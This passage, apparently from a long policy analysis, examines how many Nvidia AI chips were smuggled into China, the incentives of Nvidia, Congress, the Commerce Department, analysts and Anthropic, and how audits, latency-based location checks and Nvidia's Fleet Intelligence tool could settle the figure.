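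Comparing smuggled chips with China's own stock is a better way to judge whether the export controls work, since the rules are meant to limit what Chinese developers can use. The uncertainty also matters much more by that measure. At the bottom of the 90% interval, smuggled chips are about a fifth of the computing power in China, which would mean the controls still block most of what Chinese companies would otherwise buy. At the top they are more than half, which would make smuggling China's main source of AI chips.

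The share also depends on whether chips rented abroad count as China's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100e remotely, and that smuggled chips make up 25% of the computing power inside China but 16% when remote access is included. The lower percentage could be used to play down smuggling, but it is lower only because the total also counts Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

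What the chips are for makes a difference as well. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips supplied a median of 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, but only 6% of that for inference, which means running a trained model. The difference comes largely from the H20, which Nvidia could then sell to China lawfully. It has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic performance but fast memory, so it can keep more of its circuits busy. CNAS assumed that an H20 runs at 80% of its capacity in inference, against 12% for an H100:

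- H20: 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12
- H100: 1 × 0.12 = 0.12

On those assumptions, a lawful H20 does as much inference as a smuggled H100, even though the standard conversion counts it as about a seventh of one. In training, where CNAS assumed 60% for the H20 and 40% for the H100, the H100 does more than four times as much as the H20. Counting in H100e therefore makes smuggling look more important for inference than it is.

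CNAS's ranges are so wide that quite different summaries can be fair. Its 90% interval for smuggled chips' share of training capacity was 1% to 40%. In 2025, Grunewald told the press that smuggled chips made up between one-tenth and one-half of China's training capacity in 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. The low end of that range is CNAS's median, so someone who read only the newspaper would think smuggling was considerably more important than someone who read the paper would.

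Neither the world's stock nor China's is the right denominator for judging Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI assumes that the biggest buyers, including the five large American companies and xAI, did not resell chips to China, and that most smuggled chips came through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. Only about a quarter of Nvidia's total computing power went to owners outside the groups that it tracks separately. That quarter can't exceed 5 million H100e, since the whole world has about 20 million from all manufacturers:

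660,000 ÷ 5 million ≈ 13%

By the median estimate, roughly one-eighth or more of the computing power that Nvidia sold outside its largest accounts ended up in China. Huang's "great confidence" in his customers may be justified for the companies that bring in most of Nvidia's revenue, but it is much harder to justify for the smaller buyers, who are the focus of the smuggling cases.

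## What each side stands to gain or lose

Nearly everyone who has published or disputed a smuggling figure would benefit from a high number or a low one. That is a good reason to check their claims, but not to assume they are false. It is more useful to ask who could have changed a number that outsiders can check, such as a count of servers. Most parties could only choose how to describe such a number. The main exceptions are Nvidia, which counted Megaspeed's chips, and the Commerce Department, whose investigators decide which suspicions to pursue.

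| Party | What a high number would do | What a low number would do | Checkable numbers it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Endanger its licences and its sales in Southeast Asia | Support its case for more exports | Its inspection counts and sales records |
| Members of Congress | Strengthen the case for new bills and hearings | Make the hearings look excessive | None, though subpoenas can bring records out |
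| Commerce | Justify a bigger enforcement budget, but suggest past failure | Make licensed sales easier to defend | The number of cases that reach prosecutors |
| CNAS and Epoch AI | Draw attention to their work | Make the subject seem less urgent | Their own estimates, through the assumptions they choose |
| Anthropic | Support tighter limits on its Chinese competitors | Weaken that argument | None |

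### Nvidia's business in China

Nvidia doesn't lose money when someone smuggles its chips, because it has already sold them. But smuggled chips are a small part of its business. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 corresponds to about $14 billion worth of chips. Nvidia's total revenue in the two closest financial years was about $346 billion, according to the company accounts in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*:

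$14 billion ÷ $346 billion ≈ 4%

Nvidia's own revenue would be even lower, because server makers and resellers keep part of the price. It could probably also have sold many of the chips to other buyers.

Lawful sales to China give Nvidia a stronger motive to play down smuggling. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Huang told investors the next month that "the $50 billion China market is effectively closed to U.S. industry", as quoted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*. His figure was for the whole market, not Nvidia's expected share. By October 2025, later H20 licences had brought in only about $50 million, or about 1% of the charge, according to a summary of Nvidia's filing by Game Industry Library.

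Nvidia's sales to companies with headquarters in China fell from $25.0 billion in the financial year to January 2025 to $19.7 billion in the next. Because the rest of the business was growing so fast, their share of revenue fell from 19% to 9%. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026 alone. At that rate, winning back $25 billion a year from China would add only about 5%:

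$25 billion ÷ ($115.8 billion × 4) ≈ 5%

Nvidia's reported past sales to China depend on how it sorts its customers, and the figures don't measure diversion. For the year to January 2025, Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists $17.1 billion for China and $23.7 billion for Singapore. Nvidia later began sorting customers by headquarters, which raised the China figure for the same year to $25.0 billion and removed the separate line for Singapore. The change made the accounts less useful to anyone looking for suspicious sales through Singapore, but a company trying to hide its dependence on China would probably not want to raise its reported Chinese revenue by almost half.

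Nvidia also currently has little Chinese revenue to protect. The US government had approved H200 licences by May 2026, but sales remained uncertain, according to Moomoo's summary of an earnings call. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that Nvidia's November forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the current quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. A finding that smuggling was widespread would therefore threaten Nvidia's hoped-for sales more than its existing ones.

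Besides revenue, Huang's stated reason for wanting those sales is that China will train advanced models with or without American chips, and that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition makes them stronger. He told senators in December that American companies should be free to compete abroad with older generations of chips if the government allows it, Mollman and Feldman reported.

A high smuggling figure could help that argument. If Chinese developers get the chips anyway, a ban costs American companies lawful sales and achieves less than its supporters expect. But Nvidia could not easily make this case while Huang was saying there was no evidence of diversion. Nvidia has commercial reasons to acknowledge diversion as well as to deny it, so denial alone is weak evidence of a cover-up.

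### Southeast Asia and the tracking bills

Nvidia's accounts do not include a separate figure for Southeast Asia. Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China brought in $4.3 billion in the year to January 2026. That figure may leave out much of the hardware that reaches Southeast Asia, because sales through server makers would be recorded under the server maker's home country. Megaspeed alone imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware in about three years, much of it from server makers.

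A better guide to what Nvidia could lose is its revenue from customers other than the largest cloud companies. In the October 2026 quarter, its category for AI clouds, industry and other businesses brought in $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier and 44% of data-centre revenue. Many of these customers are American and most have nothing to do with smuggling. But the category should also include the smaller cloud companies that face the most suspicion, and stricter rules would make them harder to supply. Losing just 1% of this revenue would be expensive:

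$47.5 billion × 4 × 0.01 = $1.9 billion a year

Tracking requirements, such as the location verification in the Chip Security Act, could cause some of that loss. Nvidia has argued publicly against building remote controls into its products. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that hackers and hostile governments would be able to exploit hidden access points and "kill switches". That objection is reasonable for a switch that can disable a chip, but weaker for a system that only reports the chip's approximate location.

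Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry, because Chinese buyers might well refuse a chip that reported its location to an American company. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. In December, Huang made a milder version of the point about buyers when he said that not every customer or country would accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool.

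Opposition to tracking could have affected both how people describe the trade and how soon evidence about it becomes available, because a requirement to report chips' locations would eventually produce a count of missing chips. The effect on the 2024 and 2025 figures is probably small, since the bill could have changed them only if Congress had passed it early and applied it to chips Nvidia had already sold.

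Nvidia's fight over the GAIN AI Act was much less about smuggling. The bill, which Senator Banks sponsored and Senator Warren supported, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December. Nvidia said that it never deprives American customers to serve foreign ones and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. Huang called the bill worse for the United States than the AI Diffusion Rule.

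When chips are scarce, giving American buyers priority would reduce Nvidia's sales to China even if no chips were smuggled. Nvidia's lobbying against the bill is evidence that it wants access to China, but doesn't show how many chips are diverted.

### Lawsuits and the share price

Nvidia's legal risk comes from what it said about Megaspeed. On 9 November 2026 a shareholder, Mark Kistenmacher, sued the company and Huang. The amended complaint covers people who bought Nvidia securities between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026. It alleges that the company misled them about Megaspeed and failed to disclose Huang's relationship with one of its executives, according to *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)* (Levine, 2026). No judge has ruled on these claims, which rely largely on press reports.

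The complaint cites three sharp falls in the share price that week. From the last close before the suit to 12 November, the price fell from $186.64 to $166.19, or 11%. Nvidia's quarterly results imply about 24.2 billion shares:

$20.45 × 24.2 billion ≈ $495 billion

The size of the fall in market value shows why statements about one customer could matter more to shareholders than the $4.5 billion charge. But the fall isn't lost revenue, and investors were reacting to the espionage allegations and Huang's resignation as well as to possible smuggling.

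A second suit accuses Nvidia's directors and senior executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the relationship, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*. If the allegation is true, the executives had a personal reason to keep bad news about Megaspeed quiet, but that would not show that the bad news included smuggling.

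A large smuggling total would not by itself prove securities fraud or a crime of lying to federal officials. Shareholders suing for securities fraud have to show that a statement was false or misleading, that it mattered to investors, and that the speaker knew it was wrong or was reckless about the truth. A large total would mainly help show that the statement mattered. Statements to licensing officials carry a separate risk, since deliberately lying to federal officials about something relevant to their decision is a crime. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

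These risks also give Nvidia a reason not to publish an estimate. Shareholders would ask when it first knew about a high figure, and they could add a low one to their complaint if it later proved wrong. The lack of a figure is therefore poor evidence that Nvidia is hiding a large one. But Nvidia could affect the count at Megaspeed, because its staff chose what to inspect and which records to compare.

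### What members of Congress gain

Lawmakers who want tighter controls benefit from evidence that chips are getting past the current ones. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export control bills in April 2026, some of them on advanced chips. A high estimate of smuggling makes such bills easier to pass, but one high enough to suggest that controls can't work would make the bills harder to defend.

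Hearings also bring attention, and their political rewards have grown since the midterm elections in November. Democrats will control both chambers from January and have promised to investigate the administration. In *GOP "hunger" to remove Lutnick rises in the Senate*, Caputo and Kight (2026) report that corruption was a top concern for voters and that Senate Republicans have become more willing to resist Trump. They quote anonymous Republican aides who expect the House to impeach Lutnick, and one who described a "hunger" to remove him. Some of that hostility is personal. One senator called him arrogant and complained that he had not tried to build good relations with senators.

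More than half a dozen Republicans demanded answers from Lutnick and his deputies within about 24 hours in November, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *GOP Turns On Lutnick Over Chips* (2026). The demands came just after the elections, but also after new reports about Megaspeed, so either could have prompted them. The main claims about smuggling are older, since Warren and Banks made theirs in March.

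Members of Congress can cite either $510 million or $2.5 billion when they describe the Super Micro case. They can get more accurate figures by forcing witnesses to produce sales records and inspection reports. Senator Pete Ricketts wants subpoenas for Nvidia's board members, but so far he has asked mainly what they knew about Huang's relationships.

### Commerce's conflicting interests

The Commerce Department enforces the export rules and also approves exports. As an enforcer, it has a stronger case for funding if smuggling is widespread. Its budget request for the 2027 financial year included nearly $152 million for 290 more enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call. Lutnick told a congressional committee that agents catch offenders and "then we fine these companies and make way, way more revenue". But if smuggling proves enormous, Congress will ask why Commerce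 didn't stop it.

As a licensing authority, Commerce would find a low number more convenient, because it is easier to defend sales to China when few chips are leaking out of the legal system. Warren and Banks made the connection in March, when they said Commerce could no longer rely on assurances from executives "who have a financial stake in the outcome", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). The government has a financial stake as well, because Trump's terms for H200 sales include a 25% fee. If 40,000 H200s have entered China lawfully, as Grunewald estimates, and cost $30,000 each, the fee would come to about $300 million:

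40,000 × $30,000 × 0.25 = $300 million

That is almost exactly the $301 million that Kessler wants for BIS's enforcement unit. If sales ever reached Huang's $50 billion a year, the fee would bring in $12.5 billion.

In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), senators complained that Trump had allowed H200 exports to China on 8 December 2025, hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network that had smuggled the same chips. The government can legally license some sales and prosecute others, but the decision made it harder for officials to argue that the chips were too dangerous for China to have.

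Commerce's licensing figures also affect how people interpret the evidence on smuggling. Lutnick testified in April 2026 that no H200s had been exported to China, and Senator Chris Coons pressed him for a clearer answer, according to *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026). If Lutnick was right, any H200s in China at that point had almost certainly been diverted; otherwise, some may have been exported lawfully.

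### The reported obstruction

The most serious allegation about the Commerce Department, made by insiders in December 2026, is that Lutnick and his deputies impeded investigations into chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly halted in 2025, and frustrated investigators began passing cases to the FBI, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

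A senior administration official told Caputo and Kight that FBI agents had tried to interview Kessler as a witness, not a target, and that he did not cooperate until recent weeks. Mast has separately accused Kessler of having "outsourced" oversight of Nvidia's chips to Nvidia itself.

Commerce rejects all of this, calling the claim about the FBI a "ridiculous accusation" and saying it works consistently with the Justice Department to bring cases to a successful conclusion. It also said Kessler had strengthened export controls and that the allegations of wrongdoing had no basis in fact. Lutnick's spokesperson told CBS that the network's allegations were "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026).

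The insiders were well placed to see what happened, but some may have grievances, and readers can't judge anonymous sources. Staff shortages could also cause delays. BIS lost nearly 20% of its staff and processed about 25% fewer licences, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Those figures mostly concern licensing, but losing experienced people could slow investigations too. The case files should help distinguish between these explanations, because they would show when investigators asked for approval, who refused it and the reason given.

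The Justice and Commerce departments have pointed to six investigations that led to charges, while CBS describes dozens that stalled. Some of the stalled ones may have been weak, and others may have become part of the six. But if the allegation is true, every good case that never led to charges lowers the smuggling total in court records, which outsiders can check, and makes smuggling look smaller than it is.

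It would also suggest that the detection rate is lower than analysts assume. If the rate were 20% instead of 25%, for instance, Epoch AI's diversion estimate would rise by a quarter. The effect may be smaller, because journalists have uncovered some smuggling that Commerce did not pursue.

Lawmakers also accuse Commerce of helping the Lutnick family's business interests and investments by failing to regulate Nvidia properly. The department told Caputo and Kight that Lutnick "has fully complied with the terms of his ethics agreement", but an official can comply with such an agreement while making decisions that benefit his relatives. Democrats are also examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce influenced the Megaspeed investigation, according to Outlook India (2026).

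Everson and Pasternak (2026), writing for the campaign group Public Citizen in *Corporate Capture at Commerce*, reviewed 112 financial disclosures and found apparent conflicts of interest among more than a quarter of senior Trump appointees in the wider Commerce Department. But Commerce has 13 bureaus, and many of those officials have nothing to do with chips. To connect anyone's finances to the count of smuggled chips, investigators would need to find a case that an official slowed or dropped because of a financial interest.

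### Who funds the analysts

CNAS and Epoch AI have received grants from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risks that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which wants strict controls on chip exports. CNAS has many other donors, including defence contractors and technology companies. Epoch AI has taken money from OpenAI for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and drew criticism for disclosing this late.

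These connections give critics a reason to look for bias towards a high number. A think tank that warns about smuggling also gets more attention if the trade is large. But funders can't change the quantities in an indictment, and readers can check the cases on Epoch AI's list. Bias could enter more easily through inputs that nobody can measure, especially the detection rate.

The published work doesn't look like an attempt to get the largest possible number. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, and CNAS called its own marketplace data unreliable. The work could still be biased in subtler ways, especially since the analysts read and commented on one another's work. An estimate from a group with different funders and no ties to these analysts would be a better test than further scrutiny of their motives.

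### Anthropic and Nvidia

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a direct commercial interest in this dispute because it competes with Chinese developers, who would find it harder to catch up with fewer chips. In April 2025 it argued for keeping and strengthening the AI Diffusion Rule, and said smugglers had moved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips into China.

Nvidia replied through CNBC that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling large, heavy and sensitive electronics in this way. It also in effect accused Anthropic of trying to win by manipulating regulators. About two weeks later, in Taipei, Huang made a similar argument about the weight of Grace Blackwell systems.

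Both companies were partly right. Customs officers had reported seizures of both kinds, but the goods were ordinary computer processors and graphics cards, not data-centre accelerators, so the examples were almost irrelevant to the trade in AI servers. Nvidia's reply addressed these odd examples but not the larger claim, which has held up better. Prosecutors now allege that about $890 million worth of chips reached China.

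The quarrel continued in January 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer of using fake accounts to copy its models' abilities, and argued that copying on that scale requires advanced chips. Neither this accusation nor the White House's later one against Moonshot helps establish how many chips were smuggled.

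Nvidia and Anthropic are also business partners. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic also relies heavily on chips from Google and Amazon, which compete with Nvidia's. It therefore has reasons both to stay on good terms with Nvidia and to want tighter limits on Nvidia's exports. Nvidia, unlike Anthropic, has sales records that could help establish how many servers crossed the border.

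## What evidence could settle the number

Nvidia, the server makers and the Commerce Department already hold most of the records that could narrow the range of estimates, but nobody has publicly combined them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls assume someone can detect diversion through third countries but don't provide a way to do it. Detecting it requires matching these records or physically checking where the chips are.

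### Records that already exist

Nvidia's sales records should show which server maker bought a chip, and the server maker's records should show which machine it went into and who ordered that machine. Matching the two sets of records by serial number would show how many chips each reseller and small cloud company received, which is the most each could have diverted.

An auditor could also pick chips at random from the list and follow each one through invoices, air waybills and warehouse logs. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low in effectiveness when used alone, because people can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. They think it is most useful for checking whether American companies sold directly to forbidden buyers.

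A serial number found in China would be more revealing, because investigators could use it to identify the original sale and trace the rest of the order. A label alone could be misleading, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly moved labels between machines. Investigators could identify the chip more reliably by switching it on and checking its identity using its built-in secret key.

At the Senate hearing, Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its relevant records, "no matter how tangential" they seemed, according to Hendrix's transcript. Huang promised to share information about possible diversion, Mollman reported. But preserving the records doesn't give the committee access to them, so it will still need Nvidia's cooperation or a subpoena to see them.

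Nvidia and the server makers also hold support and repair logs. Smuggled chips would rarely appear in them, but their absence could be informative. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were all running lawfully and failed at that rate, the logs should show a steady flow of replacements:

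50,000 × 0.0045 = 225 a year

A complete absence of repairs would be suspicious but wouldn't prove smuggling, because the chips could be sitting unused in boxes or the owner could have its own spares. The replacement rate is also based on about five replacements a year, and it may not apply to Megaspeed's missing chips, most of which were probably newer models. Software-update logs are even weaker evidence, because an operator can download an update once and copy it to thousands of machines.

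BIS could publish how many serial numbers its inspectors looked for during end-use checks and how many they failed to find, which would be the nearest thing to an official missing rate. That rate could be too high, because inspectors presumably go where they suspect a problem, or too low if operators know that the inspectors are coming. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection of dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone present, test that the machines work and look for tampered labels.

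Another proposal is for BIS to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This would be harder to fake than a warehouse tour. A courier could still get a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore in that time, so the shipping record would matter as much as the deadline. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip.

Prosecutors hold the best evidence on the Super Micro case. Shipping records at Liaw's trial could show how much of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China beyond the $510 million already alleged. But prosecutors only need to prove the charges, and may leave out shipments that would complicate their case. If Liaw pleads guilty before the trial, much of the evidence may never become public.

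The "is informed" letters that Scott requested from Commerce would show which buyers officials had formally warned companies about, and when. They would not give a chip count, but combined with sales files, they could show how many chips a suspect buyer received after the warning. A short list of letters wouldn't mean that officials had few suspicions, as the Megaspeed case shows.

The Senate Banking Committee expects Lutnick to appear on 17 December, and he could supply some of the missing figures there. The most useful would be the numbers of end-use checks on AI chips, chips inspectors could not find, and investigations his department opened, closed or paused. He has a stake in the answers, and he may decline to discuss Megaspeed while the criminal investigation continues. If he says inspectors found little diversion, senators will need to know how many chips the inspectors looked for.

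### Using response times to locate a chip

Location verification could replace some of these inspections. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. The signature stops another computer from answering in the chip's place. The round-trip time gives the chip's maximum distance from the server, because no signal can travel faster than light.

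In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and could not reply in less than 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Response times can therefore show that a chip is where it should be, but they can't by themselves show that a chip is in China.

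A smuggler could put a computer near the Singapore server and have it relay messages to a chip in Shenzhen, but the round trip would still take at least 26 milliseconds. The relay works only if the verifier accepts replies that slow. If honest replies vary by 30 milliseconds and the verifier accepts them all, a relay of up to about 3,000 kilometres could go undetected.

Rajaraman and colleagues propose reducing that variation by building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that messages don't pass through the owner's computer. In their simulations, this cut the variation in the timing of honest replies to 2.6 milliseconds, which would leave a smuggler only about 260 kilometres in which to hide a chip. They have not built the system, and it could not help with chips that Nvidia has already sold.

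A simpler version could be running much sooner. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype has worked on H100s. They cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The top of that range is only about the list price of 25 B300 servers. But a chip can respond only when it is installed, switched on and connected, so the method can't find one in a warehouse or on a lorry. Someone who took control of a trusted server could also falsify the times.

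### What Fleet Intelligence can and cannot show

Nvidia had built location verification software by December 2025. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described an optional update that would use the delay in messages to indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was still examining options for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, and the A100 is an Ampere chip.

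Nvidia has released Fleet Intelligence, a free service. A data centre operator installs a small program on each machine that sends Nvidia information about the chips, including their temperature, workload and faults. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the program also checks cryptographically, daily or on demand, that each chip is genuine and its firmware has not been altered. The service supports Hopper chips but does not offer this check for them. The check would not have covered the H100s and H200s, both Hopper chips, in Hsu's case, the only case with an admitted quantity.

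Fleet Intelligence's evidence of location is less clear than its evidence of identity. Under Nvidia's setup instructions, the operator enters a "compute zone" when adding a machine, and the zone's GPS coordinates can be edited later, according to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*. An operator could presumably enter Johor for a machine in Shenzhen. If the tool also measures response times, auditors should rely on those measurements and ignore the coordinates.

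Nvidia introduced the tool as an "opt-in, customer-installed service", and it is still optional for most customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require the tool for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs, outside the United States. The announced requirement does not cover American companies or foreign buyers that use the chips themselves. The records will be used in BIS audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

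Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small share of what it has sold, since Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. The covered chips are also a poor sample, because smugglers, unlike honest operators, have no good reason to join. An executive at an American server seller with customers in Malaysia said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A low rate of missing chips among such companies would be weak evidence about the rate elsewhere.

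Rajaraman and colleagues note that an operator can also disable or remove the program. The new requirement will be useful only if Nvidia treats a machine that isn't reporting as a reason to inspect the site or stop supplying the customer.

### The Chip Security Act

On 15 May 2025, two days before Huang's denial in Taipei, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House (Reuters, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

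The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable. It could be a ping-based location test, but Commerce could instead choose inspections or company statements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The value of the data would depend heavily on that choice, because a front company could lie in its statements.

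Inspections could also miss diverted chips if operators know the date in advance, because they would have time to move or replace machines. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, notes that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. Commerce could and should add that requirement itself.

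Industry lobbyists have called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." He has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law but had a good chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott had signalled support for a group of chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed before attaching three of them to the defence bill. The Act is probably one of the three, since it was among the three chip-security bills under consideration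 in November.

If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The requirement would then produce evidence about new exports, but would do little to settle how many chips smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025.

### A random audit

An audit of past sales could address those years directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auditors draw 1,000 chips at random from the sales records and can't find 60 of them:

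60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%

Another random sample would give a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015

The true missing rate is therefore probably between 4.5% and 7.5%, or 45,000 to 75,000 chips per million sold. Auditors could get this result by looking for only a thousand chips, without knowing anything about the smugglers' methods.

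That margin assumes that the auditors draw each chip separately. In practice, this could send them to hundreds of buildings, so they would probably save time by choosing servers and checking all eight chips in each. But chips in the same server usually travel together, so finding one missing means the other seven are probably missing too. In the extreme case, 1,000 chips in 125 servers provide only 125 independent pieces of evidence:

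1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 125) ≈ 0.042

The range widens to between 1.8% and 10.2%, or 18,000 to 102,000 chips per million. Checking many servers at a few data centres could widen it further, because a single emptied building might account for most of the missing chips. Auditors can limit this by visiting more sites and checking fewer servers at each.

As with Megaspeed's chips, missing does not necessarily mean in China. Suppose the auditors investigate the 60 missing chips further and get these results:

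| What happened to the chip | Number |
|---|---|
| In storage or at another lawful site | 20 |
| Scrapped | 10 |
| Traced to China | 15 |
| Still unexplained | 15 |

Between 15 and 30 of the 1,000 chips went to China, depending on what happened to the unexplained ones. That is 1.5% to 3% before allowing for sampling error, so quoting the original 6% as the smuggling rate would overstate it by at least a factor of two. The audit could also understate smuggling if inspectors counted dummy machines as real or accepted an owner's word for chips they had not seen.

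### Comparing two lists of cases

An audit needs access to sites and company files. Analysts who have only lists of known smuggling schemes can try a method that biologists use to count animals. They compare two lists drawn up separately and see how many schemes appear on both:

total ≈ size of first list × size of second list ÷ number on both

Suppose prosecutors know of 12 schemes, journalists know of 20, and six are on both lists. The journalists have found half of the prosecutors' schemes. If they have also found half of all schemes, their 20 imply a total of 40:

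12 × 20 ÷ 6 = 40

The two lists together contain 26 different schemes, so 14 would remain undiscovered. The overlap also gives a detection rate for prosecutors, who found six of the journalists' 20 schemes, or 30%. Using that rate would be better than borrowing one from tax evasion, as Epoch AI partly did.

The calculation depends on the two groups finding schemes independently, and they don't. Journalists read indictments and write about them. Suppose they report on the six schemes that only the prosecutors had known about. The journalists' list grows to 26 and the overlap to 12:

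12 × 26 ÷ 12 = 26

The estimate falls from 40 to 26, the number of schemes already known, and so omits the 14 undiscovered ones, even though the smuggling itself has not changed. Conversely, if prosecutors mainly pursue American exporters while reporters mainly find dealers in Shenzhen, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

Analysts could reduce the first problem by crediting journalists with discovering a scheme only if they reported it before the charges became public. Commerce's internal list of investigations would also be better than a list of indictments, because it should include cases that stalled. Even a reliable estimate would give the number of schemes rather than chips, and one scheme may involve a few dozen chips or tens of thousands. Large schemes are also more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate of undiscovered schemes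 too low.

### Results that would favour a low or a high figure

An audit would distinguish best between the competing estimates if it concentrated on Nvidia's smaller customers, through whom most of the smuggled chips are thought to pass. Those customers own at most about 5 million H100e, which gives a rough idea of what auditors should find:

| Total smuggled by the end of 2025 | Share of the smaller customers' computing power |
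|---|---|
| 180,000 H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's diversion estimate | 4% |
| 660,000 H100e, its combined median | 13% |
| 1.6 million H100e, the top of its combined interval | 32% |

The percentages would be higher if these customers own fewer than 5 million H100 equivalents, and auditors would have to count a B300 as more than an H100. But the results are so far apart that a sample of 1,000 chips could distinguish them, even if clustering in servers nearly tripled the margin of error. A confirmed share in China below about 4%, with few chips left unexplained, would vindicate a low figure, while 13% or more would vindicate a high one.

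The two largest cases provide another test. The low figure would gain support if an independent inventory matched nearly all of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips by serial number and the Super Micro shipping records showed little reaching China beyond the $510 million. The high figure would gain support if Megaspeed's missing serial numbers turned up in Chinese data centres and most of Company-1's servers had crossed the border. If every chip on Epoch AI's list had reached China, a 25% detection rate would imply about 1.1 million H100e:

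282,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.1 million

The audit and the cases could also support different conclusions. If the two big cases proved smaller than they now appear but auditors still traced 13% of the smaller customers' computing power to China, most of the smuggling would be in schemes that nobody has found. If the cases were confirmed at their current size but auditors traced only 6%, the total would be about 300,000 H100e, and investigators would already know about most of the smuggling.
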